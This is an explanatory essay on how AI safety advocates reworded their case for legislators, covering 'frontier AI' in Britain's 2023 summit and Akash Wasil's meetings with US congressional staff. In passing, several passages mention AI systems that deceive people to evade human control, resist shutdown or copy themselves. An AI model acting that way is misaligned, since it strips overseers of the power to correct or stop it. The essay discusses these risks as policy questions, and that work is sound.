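# How AI safety advocates changed their language for legislators and officials

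## The forum vocabulary and the officials who had to understand it

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to and including human extinction. Its early advocates developed much of their case on internet forums, in long essays written mostly for one another in a specialised vocabulary. After chatbots made AI a political subject in 2023, more of them took that case to legislators, their aides and the civil servants who carry out the laws. Much of the vocabulary meant nothing to these officials, so the advocates changed it. Some of the new terms ended up in statutes in Europe and the United States, where the choice of a term can decide which companies a law covers.

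### The speakers and their idiom

Many of the early advocates came from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist movement formed around a group of blogs, above all LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky created in 2009. Rationalists try to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs and revise them as evidence comes in. They also tend to think that good manners and political caution should not stop people from saying what they believe is true. Effective altruists, whose movement got its name in 2011, use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good they can. They have put money and careers into global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI. Many people belong to both movements, but some identify with only one. Research institutes, grant-makers and eventually lobbying groups grew up around both movements.

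The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, by a San Francisco writer who came to the subject from outside, traces the lingo and risk scenarios of AI policy to "50 people in a hyper-niche subculture". The number is rhetorical, since the writer didn't count anyone, and part of the vocabulary is older than LessWrong. But the writer also admits spending two years in San Francisco trying to shut this kind of talk out because it sounded immature and wilfully obtuse. If the language put off a technology writer who lived among the people who used it, a legislator's aide was unlikely to like it.

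X-risk, short for existential risk, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of everyone alive, but it would not count because humanity recovered. The term also covers a future in which nobody dies but people permanently lose the power to direct their own affairs. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment means failing to do so. In a foreign ministry, "alignment" refers to what allies do. P(doom), written like a term in probability theory, is a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People who quote theirs often leave out the period it covers and whether it assumes that anyone builds the dangerous system.

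AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has caused more trouble than any of these. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined the term in 2002, partly because Goertzel needed a title for a book. Goertzel meant a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems its makers had not foreseen. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its contract with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at systems able to earn $100 billion in profit. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, finds the term too religious and prefers "powerful AI". *agi (disambiguation)* ends by treating AGI as a "shibboleth", a word that members of a group use to recognise each other. That seems about right for the forums, but it doesn't help anyone drafting a bill. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*,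 a literature review, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI.

A person's timelines are their estimates of when AGI, or something like it, will arrive. To update is to change a probability in response to evidence. People pick up this vocabulary quickly. The San Francisco writer, who still declines to be called a believer, reports having "updated" towards the view that AI matters and ends by asking readers for their timelines.

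All this usually appears in a long essay in which the author says how confident they are, reasons from first principles and answers objections before anyone has raised them. One argument for the length comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote that failed explainers have usually gone back one step towards what the listener already accepts, when they needed to go back two or more. García Martínez (2025) passes the same advice on to other advocates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account of the campaign group ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians. The advice is good, but a writer who follows it on a forum, where there is no time limit, can end up with ten thousand words.

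### One argument written twice

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind a forum member might have posted in 2022:

> Epistemic status: fairly confident in the argument, much less so in the numbers. I've updated towards shorter timelines after this year's models, and my median for AGI is now 2035. Conditional on AGI by then and no big progress on alignment, my p(doom) is around 25%, mostly because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to switch you off. Someone could argue me down to 10% or up to 50%. Even at 10%, x-risk work looks badly underfunded on the margin.

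A policy adviser with the same worry, writing in the same year for a US senator's office, might have put it like this:

> Leading AI companies say they intend to build systems that can do most work as well as people. No developer has a reliable way to make sure such a system follows instructions or accepts being shut down, and no federal law requires a developer to test for either before release. The Senator could introduce language directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish test methods within twelve months and authorising $10 million for the work.

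The adviser has replaced nearly every term with a description, describing AGI as systems that can do most work as well as people can, and alignment as following instructions and accepting shutdown. These descriptions are narrower than the terms. A forum reader would also call a system misaligned if it followed its instructions exactly but did something its makers never wanted.

The forum writer makes an enormous claim and hedges it with a disclaimer, two conditions and a range. The adviser hardly hedges, and doesn't need to, because the claims are much smaller and a staffer can check each of them: what companies say, what developers cannot yet do, and what the law does not require. But the second passage omits the 25% estimate, so someone could agree with every sentence without learning that its author, on stated assumptions, puts the chance of catastrophe that high. The adviser has given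 up a good deal of directness, which here means how far an advocate states their own full view rather than only the part they expect to be well received.

Advocates have changed their requests most of all. Forum writers end with remarks for donors and people choosing careers, which a senator can't act on. Advisers name something a senator has the power to do, along with an agency, a deadline and an amount of money. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls a British parliamentarian who interrupted an explanation halfway through to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

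### Who hears the argument

In Congress, advocates usually meet with staffers, who work for a legislator or committee, brief members and help draft bills. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, plus up to four on part-time or other limited terms. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted an average of 15 staff per office, about eight in Washington and the rest in the member's district.

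The chief of staff runs the office and is the member's most senior adviser. The legislative director leads the policy team and often handles a few subjects too. Below the director, legislative assistants draft bills and amendments, write memos and talking points, and meet advocacy groups. Legislative correspondents, generally in their first job on Capitol Hill, draft replies to constituents. These descriptions come from the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), a study of 1,377 job advertisements. Members advertising for legislative assistants describe a portfolio of one to nine issues and ask for up to two years of relevant experience in Congress. The advertisements show only what members hope for, and the Congressional Research Service warns that it cannot tell whether its sample is typical.

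The picture fits what the MIT Communication Lab tells scientists who are planning to visit a legislator's office. They should expect 15 to 30 minutes, possibly in a hallway, with a staffer who may cover education, science and agriculture. The staffer learns fast but is rarely an expert, has no time to devise a policy, and mainly decides which requests to pass on to the member. The Lab therefore advises visitors to open with their request. A ten-thousand-word essay takes about forty minutes to read at an ordinary speed, which is longer than the whole meeting.

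Committees have their own staff, who tend to be more senior, cover fewer subjects and lead on the details of bills. They are the people in Congress most likely to follow a technical argument all the way through. By Petersen's count, the number of House committee staff fell from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023.

A British member of Parliament has less help. García Martínez puts the usual team at three to five people, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and notes that some members of the House of Lords have no staff. Official figures are a little higher. In *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, a written answer about the body that sets the MPs' staffing budget, Nichols (2026) says that the budget assumes a "notional" office of five full-time posts and that many MPs employ more than five people. In oral evidence to the UK Parliament, a witness described offices with ten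 or more people on the same budget, which can mean part-time contracts.

Hiring more staff for casework does not give anyone time to read about AI, and García Martínez met very few staffers who knew the subject. The same account lists "AGI", "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards) and "frontier systems" among the terms likely to confuse them. The British government had built its 2023 summit around "frontier AI", so a term can evidently enter official use without most of Parliament learning it.

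A legislator can help a cause with a speech or a signature, but a civil servant has to find a legal power that lets the department act, money to pay for the work, and a team to run it. In the United States, even the legal power and the money are decided separately. One set of committees authorises a programme, and the Appropriations committees decide, usually year by year, how much to spend on it. The National AI Initiative Act, for example, authorised $4.8 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation but supplied none of the money. The adviser's request for $10 million in the invented memo is similarly incomplete, because the work would need both an authorisation and an appropriation.

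Officials must also apply the words to actual companies. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* separates definitions made for building AI, for studying it and for regulating it. Researchers can work for years towards a loosely defined goal, but regulators cannot, because the definition in a statute determines both what the law covers and what the agency may do. Courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge might give "frontier AI" a sense that no specialist intended. Precise numerical thresholds can also go out of date. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government had to revise the figure six times within a decade because computers improved so fast.

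### Three kinds of change

People who say that AI safety advocates changed their language may mean that the advocates replaced a word, stressed a different danger, or wrote a different kind of document. These changes are easy to confuse, but they do not deserve the same praise or blame.

Plainer words can make a claim easier to understand with little loss of meaning, as when "x-risk" becomes "a risk of human extinction". But they can also influence how listeners think about AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers favour definitions of AI that stress technical function, while policymakers favour ones that stress human-like performance. They suggested that defining AI by human-like performance might prime policymakers to think about future threats.

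Stressing a different danger changes which policy makes sense. Suppose the adviser had told the Senator, in plain English, that terrorists might use a new model to design a pathogen, or that a rival state might steal it. Both warnings could be true, and the Senator would then have good reason to support checks on users and stronger server security. But neither measure would do much about a system that resists its own operators. An advocate who privately fears the system far more than the terrorist would not be fully direct in giving only these warnings, a problem that doesn't arise when someone merely explains what alignment means.

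An advocate can express the same fear in the same words in a forum essay, a two-page policy memo, or model legislation, which is bill text that an advocacy group writes for a legislator to adopt or adapt. A memo has room for only a little of an essay's reasoning, and the operative clauses of a bill have room for almost none, but whoever writes those clauses must settle definitions that an essayist can leave open.

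In the invented pair of passages, both the words and the document changed. The second passage still describes a system that its operators cannot control, but it no longer mentions extinction, the outcome that made the forum writer care. Advocates can use plain language and still mention extinction. ControlAI's staff, for example, explain the jargon in their briefings and keep the word "extinction" in the statement they ask lawmakers to support.

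Most accounts of how officials received the new language come from the advocates themselves, including García Martínez's two reports and an American one based on meetings with congressional staff in 2023. These advocates have a cause to promote, and they met only the people who agreed to see them. Their hosts were also polite. García Martínez acknowledges that parliamentarians will not tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, and says it is safer to watch what they do next, such as offering an introduction or sponsoring an event. Staffers could correct these accounts, but in Congress at least they are expected to stay out of public view, and their names rarely appear on what they write. The British accounts also focus more on members than on staffers. Of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez had given by February 2026, only 14 were for staffers alone.

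## "Frontier AI" in Britain, 2023

In September 2023 the British government renamed its AI taskforce after "frontier AI", a term that a group of policy researchers had defined two months before. By the start of November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, had agreed to a declaration about the risks of frontier AI.

### How "frontier" came to mean danger

Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the term's origins, cites the Oxford English Dictionary, whose examples of "frontier" meaning "cutting-edge" include a 1955 sentence about guided missiles. The phrase "frontier AI" appears in the news database Nexis only from about 2018, often in Chinese sources and with no hint of danger. In March 2018 China Daily reported a minister's promise to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues", and in April CIO Magazine wrote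 that China led in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The first academic article found in a search of the Scopus database, from 2019, was about medicine.

On 6 July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used "frontier AI" in a new sense, to mean "highly capable foundation models" whose dangerous capabilities might be "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Developers train a foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples were a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, one that spreads tailored disinformation with hardly any instruction, one with unprecedented hacking ability, and one that evades human control by deceiving people. Forum writers had worried about deceptive AI for years under the heading of misalignment, and the paper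 listed it after three threats that any defence ministry would recognise.

The definition includes the word "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They argued that new abilities can appear without warning, that released models are hard to control, and that copies spread quickly. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might qualify, and to start with those trained using a very large amount of computing power. They asked for safety standards, registration and reporting, and a means of enforcement, perhaps a licence. They left out specialised systems, such as one built to search for toxic molecules, because they thought narrower laws would suit these better. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

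Four days later Anderljung and two of the co-authors summarised the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and slightly reworded the definition, so that the capabilities were now "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Then, on 26 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies defined frontier models as large machine-learning models whose abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition did not mention danger. Read literally, it also excluded every model the four companies were then selling, since no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing model.

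### Choosing a word for officials

Oliver Guest's *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023) advised people who were trying to improve government policy on AI risk. Guest compared six terms, looking for one that captured the systems the speaker had in mind without needlessly putting the audience off.

| Term | What it does well | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Picks out the most advanced models at a given moment | Misses older models that may still be dangerous; can make the speaker seem close to industry |
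| Advanced AI | Neutral and free of jargon, so a good default | The speaker has to say what counts as advanced |
| General-purpose AI | Covers systems that do many tasks; sounds less speculative than AGI | Sets a low bar, since GPT-4 already meets it |
| AGI | Covers the same breadth, and some companies say they are building it | Sounds like science fiction; some critics hear marketing |
| Transformative AI | Points to effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | Jargon, and experts disagree about what it means |
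| Superintelligence | Points to systems much smarter than people | Sounds like science fiction; systems could be very dangerous without being that smart |

Guest thought that many people found "AGI" off-putting because it sounded like science fiction, and that many would find "superintelligence" weird. Listeners associated "AGI" with the AI safety community and OpenAI, and "superintelligence" was the title of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Guest also worried that the more people heard AGI was possible, the more of them might try to build it.

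Guest thought "frontier" would be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. Guest pointed to John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a recent bill called the Endless Frontier Act, and suggested that the word evoked discovery and innovation. One person consulted associated it instead with American expansion and colonialism. Guest based this informal advice on personal impressions and comments from a few colleagues. A slogan and a bill's title show that American politicians like the word, but not that they would like the regulations that came with it.

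Guest also noticed that "frontier AI" already had two meanings. Most people used it for the newest and most capable models, but Anderljung and colleagues used it for models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The difference is easy to miss because the newest models may well be the most dangerous.

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in the summer of 2023, was frontier AI in the sense of "newest" but not in the sense of "dangerous". Guest used it as the example of frontier AI, whereas Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities of the severity they had in mind. If a small company released a model in 2028 that was two years behind the leaders but could talk an amateur through making a nerve agent, a law about the newest models would not cover it. A law that followed Anderljung's definition would, and should, because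 the nerve agent would be just as deadly whatever the model's rank.

### How the argument reached Sunak's government

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced its Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. That month Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI companies, wrote in the Financial Times about a corporate race towards "God-like" AI. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* reports that the article warned this could, in the worst case, "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Two months later the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce. According to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

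In between, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said that Sunak surprised the visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak later said on Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons, that talking to these three was the "particular moment that led to the summit". Downing Street's public summary, reproduced in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

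The former Prime Minister credits company chiefs and does not mention forum writers or campaigners. But advocates also contributed, because the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had organised the declaration that worried Sunak. Advocates also took jobs in government. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. By September the taskforce had hired people from the Center for AI Safety and from Redwood Research, another safety group. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also lists ARC Evals as a partner. ARC Evals had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

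Hogarth wrote that report, and its language differs sharply from that of the newspaper article five months earlier. It says that an AI system approaching human ability at writing software "could increase cybersecurity threats", and that one that got better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". Hogarth gave these "frontier risks" as the reason for renaming the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Twelve days later a minister explained the change to Parliament. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) gives the original purpose of the £100 million as helping Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI", and says the new name acknowledges the taskforce's "role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". Someone who didn't know the July definition could easily have missed the shift, because "frontier" suggests opportunity more than danger.

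### Two government definitions in two months

The government took its September definition of "frontier AI" from the researchers. O'Callaghan (2023), in *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, and UKTN (2023) both reported the definition, which matches the one in the July post for the Centre for the Governance of AI word for word, including the phrase "severely threaten public safety and global security".

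By October the government had a different definition. A paper from the Government Office for Science, GO-Science (2023), gives "the government's chosen definition" as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The wording is very close to the Frontier Model Forum's, with "match or" added, and it does not mention danger. In its introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government said it had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors".

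If Anderljung and colleagues were right about GPT-4, it was not frontier AI under the September definition. It was under the October definition, although the model's standing had not changed. The word "today's" in the new definition was also ambiguous. If it meant October 2023, GPT-4's level would be a permanent threshold, and many unremarkable later models would count as frontier AI. If it meant the date on which the definition was applied, every model would drop out of the category soon after a better one appeared, however dangerous it remained. Diplomats could accept that ambiguity in a summit agenda, but American legislators who later put "frontier model" into statutes had to be more exact.

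### Alignment in diplomatic English

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government's introduction to the summit singled out two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as someone using AI to help with a biological attack. The second was loss of control, which covered the risks of advanced systems that ought to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) changes the second of these to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A forum writer would have described an AI system that pursues a goal nobody gave it and resists being switched off. The declaration keeps the forum's technical term, "alignment", but omits the scenario that explains why the problem matters. It does add "with human intent", so a foreign ministry would at least know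 that "alignment" here doesn't mean alliances between countries. The declaration also drops the word "values", which was in the introduction. That may have made agreement easier for a group that included China, Saudi Arabia and the United States, but the text gives no reason for the change and doesn't specify whose intent counts.

The declaration's strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is milder than the "existential threats" in Downing Street's summary in May. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noted that the text did not go as far as AI takeover or human extinction. The commenter still gave the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, and thought the number and importance of the countries very good. Discussion at the summit was blunter. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS,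 lists "rogue AI" and "superalignment", OpenAI's term for its effort to align superintelligence, among the main subjects. A researcher quoted in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, warned that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". If specialists had not settled what alignment required, governments could accept the term while agreeing on little of substance.

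The declaration also widened the meaning of "frontier". The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), had left out powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The declaration covers general-purpose models as capable as the best available, and adds "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. It therefore restored some of the July paper's concern with danger, but applied it to systems that the July paper had excluded.

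On the summit's second day, the Technology Secretary told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). "Frontier" had been in the taskforce's name for eight weeks. Ministers later renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

### Did industry choose the word?

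In October, the government published the agenda for the summit's first day. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who later took part in the summit, wrote that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source for the claim that OpenAI had coined the term. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", and the term seemed to have been in use earlier.

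Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the paper. Of its 24 authors, four listed OpenAI as an affiliation and a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Four more listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, and the other 15 listed no AI developer. The phrase was also in print by 2018. A newspaper search cannot show what people were saying inside OpenAI, but no published evidence supports Stilgoe's claim about the phrase's origin.

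The complaint about the agenda holds up better, and it does not depend on who coined the term. OpenAI published the July paper on its own website, and the government's October definition closely resembled one from an industry body. Jade Leung, a lead author of the paper who was then at OpenAI, later became the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer. TIME's account of the bargaining over access also supports the complaint. In June Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, although no one had yet worked out what that meant. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and the companies refused. The officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake and decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more.

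Other critics were more concerned with what "frontier" left out. The government said that bias, misinformation and mass automation were better handled in other international forums and at home. The day before the summit, Stilgoe and others held a fringe event on policing, workers' rights, climate and privacy. Marsh argued in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that Britain need not have fully backed "the Frontier Risks narrative" when automated systems were already making harmful decisions about welfare payments and credit scores.

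These critics knew where the argument came from and went back to the older terms. The Institute for the Future of Work described the summit as being about the future "x-risk" of "god-like" frontier AI, using both expressions that the government had avoided. The softer language may still have helped with officials who were new to the subject.

### The terms in 2025 and 2026

In later use, "frontier" has mostly meant "newest", and the word has spread from models to their makers. TIME's article of January 2025 refers to "the so-called frontier AI labs", the few groups responsible for the most capable models, and the phrase "the three frontier labs" appears in Sunak's podcast interview. Official security language still describes the danger, but in plainer words. The House of Lords Library quotes Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who in October 2025 described AI systems that "may evade human oversight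 and control" as a potential future risk and called this "the next frontier". Two years after Guest's guide, McCallum avoided every suspect term but still felt a need to rule out science fiction, adding, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios."

Critics still object to the framing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that "x-risk" became the main focus in 2023 and often drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest* asks who sets the agenda for frontier AI and who controls the means of producing it, and argues that talk of safety testing displaced these questions at Bletchley.

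"AGI" has lost support among people who take advanced AI seriously, including the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who argued in 2026 that the term had stopped being useful. When AI could do only single tasks, such as reading postcodes, "AGI" indicated a clear enough direction that its exact meaning hardly mattered. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, partly because their abilities are so uneven. Serious people say that AGI has already arrived while others put it a decade or more away, and they may disagree only about the word. By 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had expressed a similar regret, saying that GPT-3 was certainly general but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI.

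Toner would rather name the event that is supposed to change everything, such as AI fully automating AI research or no longer needing people to supply its energy and chips. Toner recommends "superintelligence" as a single term for systems far beyond today's. Guest had ranked that word among the worst choices for a general audience, and it has since returned to official speech. Their reasons are compatible, since Guest was worried about how a word sounds and Toner about whether two people who use it mean the same thing. Toner expects "superintelligence" to work for now because the technology is still far enough away that the term's vagueness does little harm, as was true of "AGI" twenty years ago. One reader of the essay doubted this, having already seen misleading definitions of the term.

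## Fifty to seventy meetings with congressional staff

In May and June 2023, as Sunak's government was setting up its taskforce, Akash Wasil held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with staffers in the US Congress. He had started working on policy projects that March at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the declaration that worried Sunak. Before that, he had done little policy work outside student politics. Later that year he described the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written conversation with the user hath on LessWrong, where Wasil posted first as Akash and then as Orpheus16.

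### How he got in

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Wasil was helping with the Center's reply, which supported licences for frontier AI, and he began to wonder what policymakers would think of such ideas. He asked 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, but the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and the few who had spoken to one had discussed other subjects.

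Most of them told him the work seemed important and neglected, but they weren't sure how to go about it. Several encouraged him, but one "fairly prominent" person told him not to go. Wasil thought a clumsy advocate could do harm. He read books about Congress, rehearsed meetings with policymakers he already knew, and asked them for blunt criticism. The trip was his own idea, and the Center approved it.

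He then sent a short mass email to staffers who worked on technology policy, with a line or two about the Center and another about the NTIA response. He was impressed by how many answered, and doubted that he could have got so many meetings on any other subject. ChatGPT was about six months old, and staffers told him they were desperate to catch up.

### In the room

Wasil met staffers in their offices or on Zoom. Most were legislative assistants or correspondents, and a few were legislative directors. He asked whether they had any questions about AI, and they usually told him to begin. He introduced himself and the Center, said he was focusing on "global security risks from advanced AI", outlined some ideas he was considering for the NTIA, and stopped for questions.

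Some staffers asked him what a large language model was, or how many companies were building frontier AI. Some wanted to hear more about extinction. Others asked what to do about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. A staffer who covers technology may have to answer a constituent's letter about deepfakes at short notice, while a forum writer could spend years on misalignment without forming a view on them.

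Many staffers also asked to see the licensing scheme drafted as a bill, even a short one, but Wasil hadn't brought one. Drafting a bill means deciding which models need a licence, who issues it, and what happens to a company that trains a model without one. He came away thinking that staffers take more seriously the visitors who have done this work.

He also wished he had made the NTIA response, which ran to more than 20 pages, much shorter. He began bringing a printed page that explained the Center and summarised the proposals only halfway through the trip. Later guides to memo writing also recommend a one-page summary. He wished he had brought business cards too, because people in Washington seemed to love them.

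Afterwards he sent the finished response to everyone he had met. A minority of the staffers kept in touch by sending questions, introducing him to colleagues or asking to work on a proposal together. Some sent him drafts their offices were working on, and he met two members of Congress this way. He thought these few contacts accounted for most of the good the trip did.

### Concern without a plan

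Most of the staffers Wasil met had no strong opinion about AI risk and were willing to listen, though he had expected people to laugh at talk of extinction or call it science fiction. Many said they could see how AI might threaten global security. Some were already worried about AIs like Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, and were glad that someone was working on the problem. Guest had worried about terms that sounded like science fiction, but these staffers already understood Wasil's concern because of science fiction.

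Staffers who seemed sincerely worried about extinction generally had no plans to do anything about it and did not expect their member to either. Rationalists and effective altruists who decide that something could end humanity often feel that they should consider working on it, and Wasil realised in Washington how unusual this is. He estimated that a staffer has about a hundred priorities, and he thought he had mostly moved AI risk a little higher on the list.

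About 10% of offices told Wasil that their member was very interested in AI and was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill, or roughly one for every fifteen meetings. The two figures measure different things, since a member could be eager to legislate on deepfakes but have no interest in extinction. When hath asked what the sympathetic staffers had in common, such as region or party, Wasil could see no pattern in so few people.

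A bill needs only one member to introduce it, and one well-placed staffer can persuade that member, so even four can matter. Wasil thought most of the trip's value probably came from finding these people and getting to know them.

### The danger he put last

Wasil mentioned loss of control, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build successively better AI systems. But he included them in a longer list of threats and seldom made them his main point. As he remembered it, the list drew on an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. That overview also covered malicious use and competitive races, which Wasil thought people found less speculative than rogue AIs.

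"Global security risks" was a convenient heading for such a list because it covered every item, and a listener could accept it without believing any particular story about how AI might go wrong. For the same reason, a staffer who agreed that AI could threaten global security had agreed to very little. Wasil could accurately report that a staffer took the risks seriously even if that staffer had left the meeting thinking about terrorists using a chatbot.

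When he wrote the account, Wasil wished he had stressed loss of control and related dangers more. In a reply to a reader, he added that he now put more emphasis on explaining sudden jumps in ability and AIs that automate AI research, and that people were more interested in these subjects than before.

### A sentence that fitted the meeting

On 30 May, in the middle of the trip, the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. Wasil had helped to draft it before he left for Washington, so what staffers told him there did not affect the wording.

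Wasil had doubted that the statement would add anything, because in March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had already published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later judged that helping with the one-sentence statement had done more than a hundred times as much good as many of his other projects. That is a guess, but the statement did attract people who hadn't signed the pause letter. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that few people at the leading AI companies had signed the March letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the new statement, along with more than 350 other executives, researchers and engineers.

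The statement is short because the signatories, as Mecklin (2023) explained, did not necessarily share a view of what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks told Roose that the Center had not wanted to dilute the message with "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had worried only in private.

The forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* announced the statement on the day it was published, to readers who already knew the jargon. The post expressed the hope that the statement would bring "AI x-risk further into the overton window" (the range of views people can express in public without seeming absurd) and "improve epistemics" (the quality of people's reasoning). The drafters used none of these terms in the statement itself, but they kept the most alarming part of the forum's case, extinction.

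This made the statement useful in a congressional office. A visitor can read it aloud in about ten seconds, and a staffer can repeat it to the member without explaining any terms. Governments already have agencies and budgets for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the comparison gives officials some idea of how large a problem the signatories had in mind. The signatures show that the visitor isn't the only person who believes this. Ted Lieu, a member of the House of Representatives, signed the statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists people who wrote standard textbooks on AI among the other signatories.

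After the statement was published, Wasil referred to it when he introduced himself. Another signatory, commenting later on the forum announcement, described showing the full text on a slide in almost every talk to government officials, and ControlAI's staff used it in their British briefings. But the statement contains no request, so a staffer who agreed with it would still have needed a draft bill, which Wasil did not have.

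The statement's brevity also let people sign it without meaning the same thing. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier admitted signing it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Schneier had taken it to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a risk to take seriously but not panic over, and was surprised by the headlines. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" Schneier wrote. We don't know how many others read it the same way, but an advocate who shows a staffer the list of names as proof that hundreds of experts fear extinction is overstating the case, because at least one of those who signed did not.

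Other critics disliked the emphasis on extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that the Covid pandemic was not over, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change, which the statement left out, had very likely already begun. They also objected that industry leaders were asking for rules that would strengthen their own position. Any staffer with many competing priorities might raise the objection about urgency, and a single sentence about extinction doesn't answer it, so an advocate has to explain in person why the work cannot wait.

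### Saying what you believe

Wasil found the AI safety people in Washington harder to deal with than the staffers. He wrote that their culture discouraged "high-directness advocacy", in which a speaker mainly tries to convey what they believe rather than "a set of beliefs that will land well with your audience". The difference is one of degree, since every advocate leaves something out and most try to be understood.

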